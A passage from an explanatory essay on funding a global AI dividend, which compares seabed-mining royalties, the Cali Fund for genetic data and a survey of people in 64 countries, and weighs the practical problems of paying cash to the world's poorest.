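It has shared no mining revenue, because nobody has mined the seabed commercially under its rules. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) describes delegates still negotiating the mining regulations, while 46 countries want a pause or moratorium because of environmental risks. A company has also moved to seek permission under the law of the United States, which never joined the convention.

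The payments would be small even if mining began. *Equity, Benefit-Sharing and Financial Architecture in the International Seabed Area* (Mpoto Bombaka and Tippet, 2026) estimates what each country would receive from six mines under the Authority's proposed formula. The average African country would get $344,000 a year at first and $3.4 million a year from 2036. The larger amount, paid to 54 countries, would come to about 12 cents a year for each of Africa's 1.5 billion people. The Authority's own costs, its mining arm and compensation for countries that lose mineral sales would come out of the revenue first, and no country is guaranteed a minimum. Greenpeace, which opposes seabed mining, commissioned the study, but the revenue projections come from a model that MIT researchers built for the Authority.

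The Authority is now discussing a Common Heritage Fund for research and training instead of direct payments. *ISA rules leave seabed mining stuck without benefit sharing* reports that critics think this abandons the original aim of reducing inequality between countries.

Article 82 of the United Nations convention sets a separate rule for oil, gas and minerals on the part of a country's continental shelf more than 200 nautical miles from its coast. The country can exploit them but must pay a share of production, which the Authority passes on to other countries. It pays nothing for the first five years at a site. According to UNCLOS Debate's *Article 82*, the rate is 1 percent in the sixth year and rises by one percentage point a year until it reaches 7 percent in the twelfth, where it stays.

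A site that produced $5 billion a year for twenty years would pay $4.2 billion, or 4.2 percent of its total output. But oil fields usually produce most when they are new. If output fell by 10 percent a year, the share would be only 2.5 percent, because much of the oil would come out during the first five years, when no payment is due.

Canada's Bay du Nord oil project, about 500 kilometres off Newfoundland, would probably be the first to trigger these payments. The Canadian Press' *Ottawa agrees to cover Bay du Nord oil project’s UN fees* (2026) reports that the payments could reach $1 billion and that the federal government has agreed to make them so that Equinor, the Norwegian company behind the project, doesn't have to. The environmental group Environmental Defence calls this a subsidy. Other countries would receive the same amount either way, but Canadian taxpayers would pay it. An AI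 treaty that made governments responsible for payment could also leave taxpayers paying instead of companies.

### The Cali Fund and its $7,085

Genetic data has more in common with AI training data. Scientists record the genes of plants, animals and microbes in open databases, and companies use the data for free to develop medicines, cosmetics and seeds. In 2024 almost every country agreed to create the Cali Fund and ask these companies to pay into it. The fund opened in February 2025.

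According to the Cali Fund's *MPTF Office Generic Annual Narrative Report* (2026), companies are asked to pay the fund 1 percent of their profit or 0.1 percent of their revenue if they pass two of three thresholds: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales or $5 million in profit. Half of the money is for indigenous peoples and local communities, and the rest supports conservation in developing countries.

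An analysis for the negotiators estimated that the fund could raise $1 billion to $10 billion a year. By October 2026 it had collected $7,085 in total. The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026) lists the contributors as Prozomix ($5,000), E-BIOM ($1,085) and TierraViva AI ($1,000). Two other companies had pledged another $3,571.

The main reason is that the final agreement says only that companies "should" pay, although many African and Latin American governments wanted a binding rule and negotiating texts had used "shall" and "will". Dwyer (2025), in *Revealed*, calculated that the drugmaker AstraZeneca might contribute $54 million to $88 million a year at the suggested rates. A board would find it hard to justify that expense while its competitors paid nothing, and no country has passed a law that rewards companies for contributing.

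Dwyer also obtained emails showing that British officials invited AstraZeneca and GSK to be among the first donors. AstraZeneca was still assessing its position, and GSK was waiting for details. The British drug industry's trade association insisted that payment stay voluntary and urged the government to discourage national laws on the subject. Such laws could have solved the companies' problem by making their competitors pay too. A consultancy had told the government that a compulsory levy on British profits would raise about $85 million a year, 12,000 times what the whole fund has received.

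The companies also want to know how the fund will spend the money, and they want a guarantee that a country won't charge them again for the same data. An international drug industry federation says the scheme overlaps with existing law and misunderstands how researchers use genetic data. Better rules might bring in some donations, but companies would still benefit from letting others pay.

The UN biodiversity summit in October 2026 did not look likely to change this. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that countries signed off on all the major texts. The draft decision in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* keeps the suggested rates and would let the fund make early payments once it has $150 million, about 21,000 times what it had collected. Devex quotes a critic who is "absolutely adamantly opposed" to creating new institutions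 because the world keeps starting them and then underfunding them.

Governments have also argued over how to divide the money. Makowska Curran (2026) found that a formula based on where genetic data came from would send nearly half of it to wealthy research economies and 6.4 percent to African states. An AI fund that paid countries according to where training data came from would have the same problem.

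Binding agreements have done better in two cases where the money came through a government that could collect it. A small levy that France has charged airline passengers since 2006 has raised more than €1 billion for Unitaid, an agency that works on HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. The Marshall Islands pays residents about $800 a year from a trust fund that the United States largely financed under an agreement between the two governments, partly as compensation for nuclear tests.

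Low rates would raise little even if every AI company paid. At the Cali Fund's rate of 0.1 percent of revenue, OpenAI and Anthropic would together contribute about $118 million a year, or 1.4 cents per person on earth. Higher rates are easier to agree on before those who would pay have much to lose. Hertz warns that people who have made fortunes rarely volunteer to share them.

### What people in 64 countries wanted

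In 2026, the Windfall Trust and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project surveyed 1,041 people in 64 countries about work and AI wealth. Participants also voted on one another's written answers. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* reports the results.

| Question | Most common answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|
| Why should people share AI's benefits? | AI is built on shared human knowledge (46%) | Job losses (32%); use of personal data without consent (13%) |
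| What would you want for your community if AI automated many jobs? | Free public services (57%) | Direct cash (10%) |
| How should a global AI fund deliver help? | Cash straight to people (67%) | Government grants or better public services (9%) |
| Which regions should come first? | The poorest, even if AI isn't the cause (64%) | – |
| Who should run a new fund? | A small expert team (52%) | – |
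| Who should run a fund of global size? | A large representative council (69%) | – |

The answers about public services and cash seem to conflict. The Collective Intelligence Project suspects that people want services but don't trust governments to provide them. That is plausible, since 56 percent distrusted their own government and nearly half named corruption as a concern about an AI wealth fund. People may also doubt that a global fund could run a local school. For the council, 48 percent wanted members chosen mainly for expertise, 34 percent preferred elections and 11 percent wanted governments to appoint them.

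The results favour starting with the poorest, as the Windfall Trust proposes, over Hertz's focus on automation. They give less support to replacing work with a dividend. When participants compared two future societies, 52 percent chose guaranteed jobs with shorter hours and 39 percent chose a guaranteed income. In Europe, job losses were a slightly more popular reason for sharing than shared knowledge, and in the Middle East and North Africa they were clearly more popular.

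The survey is a poor guide to world opinion. The organisers recruited about 16 people per country online through Prolific. Two thirds of the participants were under 35, and nearly all encountered AI at least once a week. Few people in extreme poverty could have taken part, although a fund that started with the poorest would pay them first. The Windfall Trust also supports a global dividend. The published answers are about how to divide a hypothetical fund, so respondents could be generous without giving up any money. An American might answer differently if choosing between $1,020 for every American and $43 for everyone in the world.

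### Getting the money to people

About 800 million people have no official proof of identity, which makes it hard to pay everyone exactly once. Fingerprints and iris scans can detect people who register twice. India has enrolled more than a billion people this way, but the scanners sometimes reject elderly people and labourers with worn fingertips, so any such system needs another way to prove who someone is.

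A fund for the poorest also needs a way to identify them. During the pandemic, Togo's program used satellite images and phone records to choose recipients and paid them by mobile phone, so it missed people without phones. Paying everyone in a poor district is simpler and harder to manipulate, but some of the money goes to people who need it less.

More than a billion adults have no bank or mobile-money account. Fees also matter more when payments are small. If each transfer cost $1, an annual dividend of $43 would lose 28 percent of its value if paid monthly, but only 2 percent if paid once a year. Theft is a risk even for experienced organisations. GiveDirectly found that some of its own staff in the Democratic Republic of Congo had helped to steal about $900,000 from its recipients in 2022.

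About half of the world's extremely poor people live in countries with wars or very weak governments. Rulers there can block payments, tax them or demand the list of recipients. In 2019 the World Food Programme suspended part of its food aid in Yemen because the Houthi authorities resisted its plan to stop theft by registering recipients' fingerprints. Banks can take a share too. The Thomson Reuters Foundation reported in 2021 that Lebanese banks had absorbed between a third and half of the UN's cash aid by converting dollars at a poor rate.

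Sending money straight to people's phones avoids the treasury, but the fund would still need permission from the phone regulator and the central bank. The World Inequality Lab proposes paying governments directly and setting conditions, such as progress on health and education. An honest government might fail to meet them because its administration is weak, and others might invent their figures. Even a cooperative government could cut its own spending on the poor once the dividend arrived.

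If people receive money but shops have no more to sell, prices rise. Dennis Egger, Johannes Haushofer, Edward Miguel and colleagues tested this in Kenya, where GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,000 households. The money equalled about 15 percent of the local economy's yearly output, but average prices rose by only 0.1 percent, apparently because shops and workers could easily supply more. Neighbours who received nothing also became better off. Results may be worse in remote places. A cash programme in the Philippines raised the prices of eggs and fish in isolated villages, and as a result young children in families outside the programme grew less.

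Nobody has tested payments on the scale of a global dividend. In a country with a yearly output of $800 per person, where half the people live in extreme poverty, paying each person in that half $437 a year would bring in foreign money worth 27 percent of national output. That would probably push up the exchange rate, which hurts farmers and factories that export, and raise the price of things the country can't import, such as housing. A fund could limit these effects by raising payments over several years, giving farmers, builders and traders time to expand. Paying everyone $43 a year would bring in only about 5 percent of output and cause far less disruption, but it would leave most of the country's poorest people in extreme poverty.
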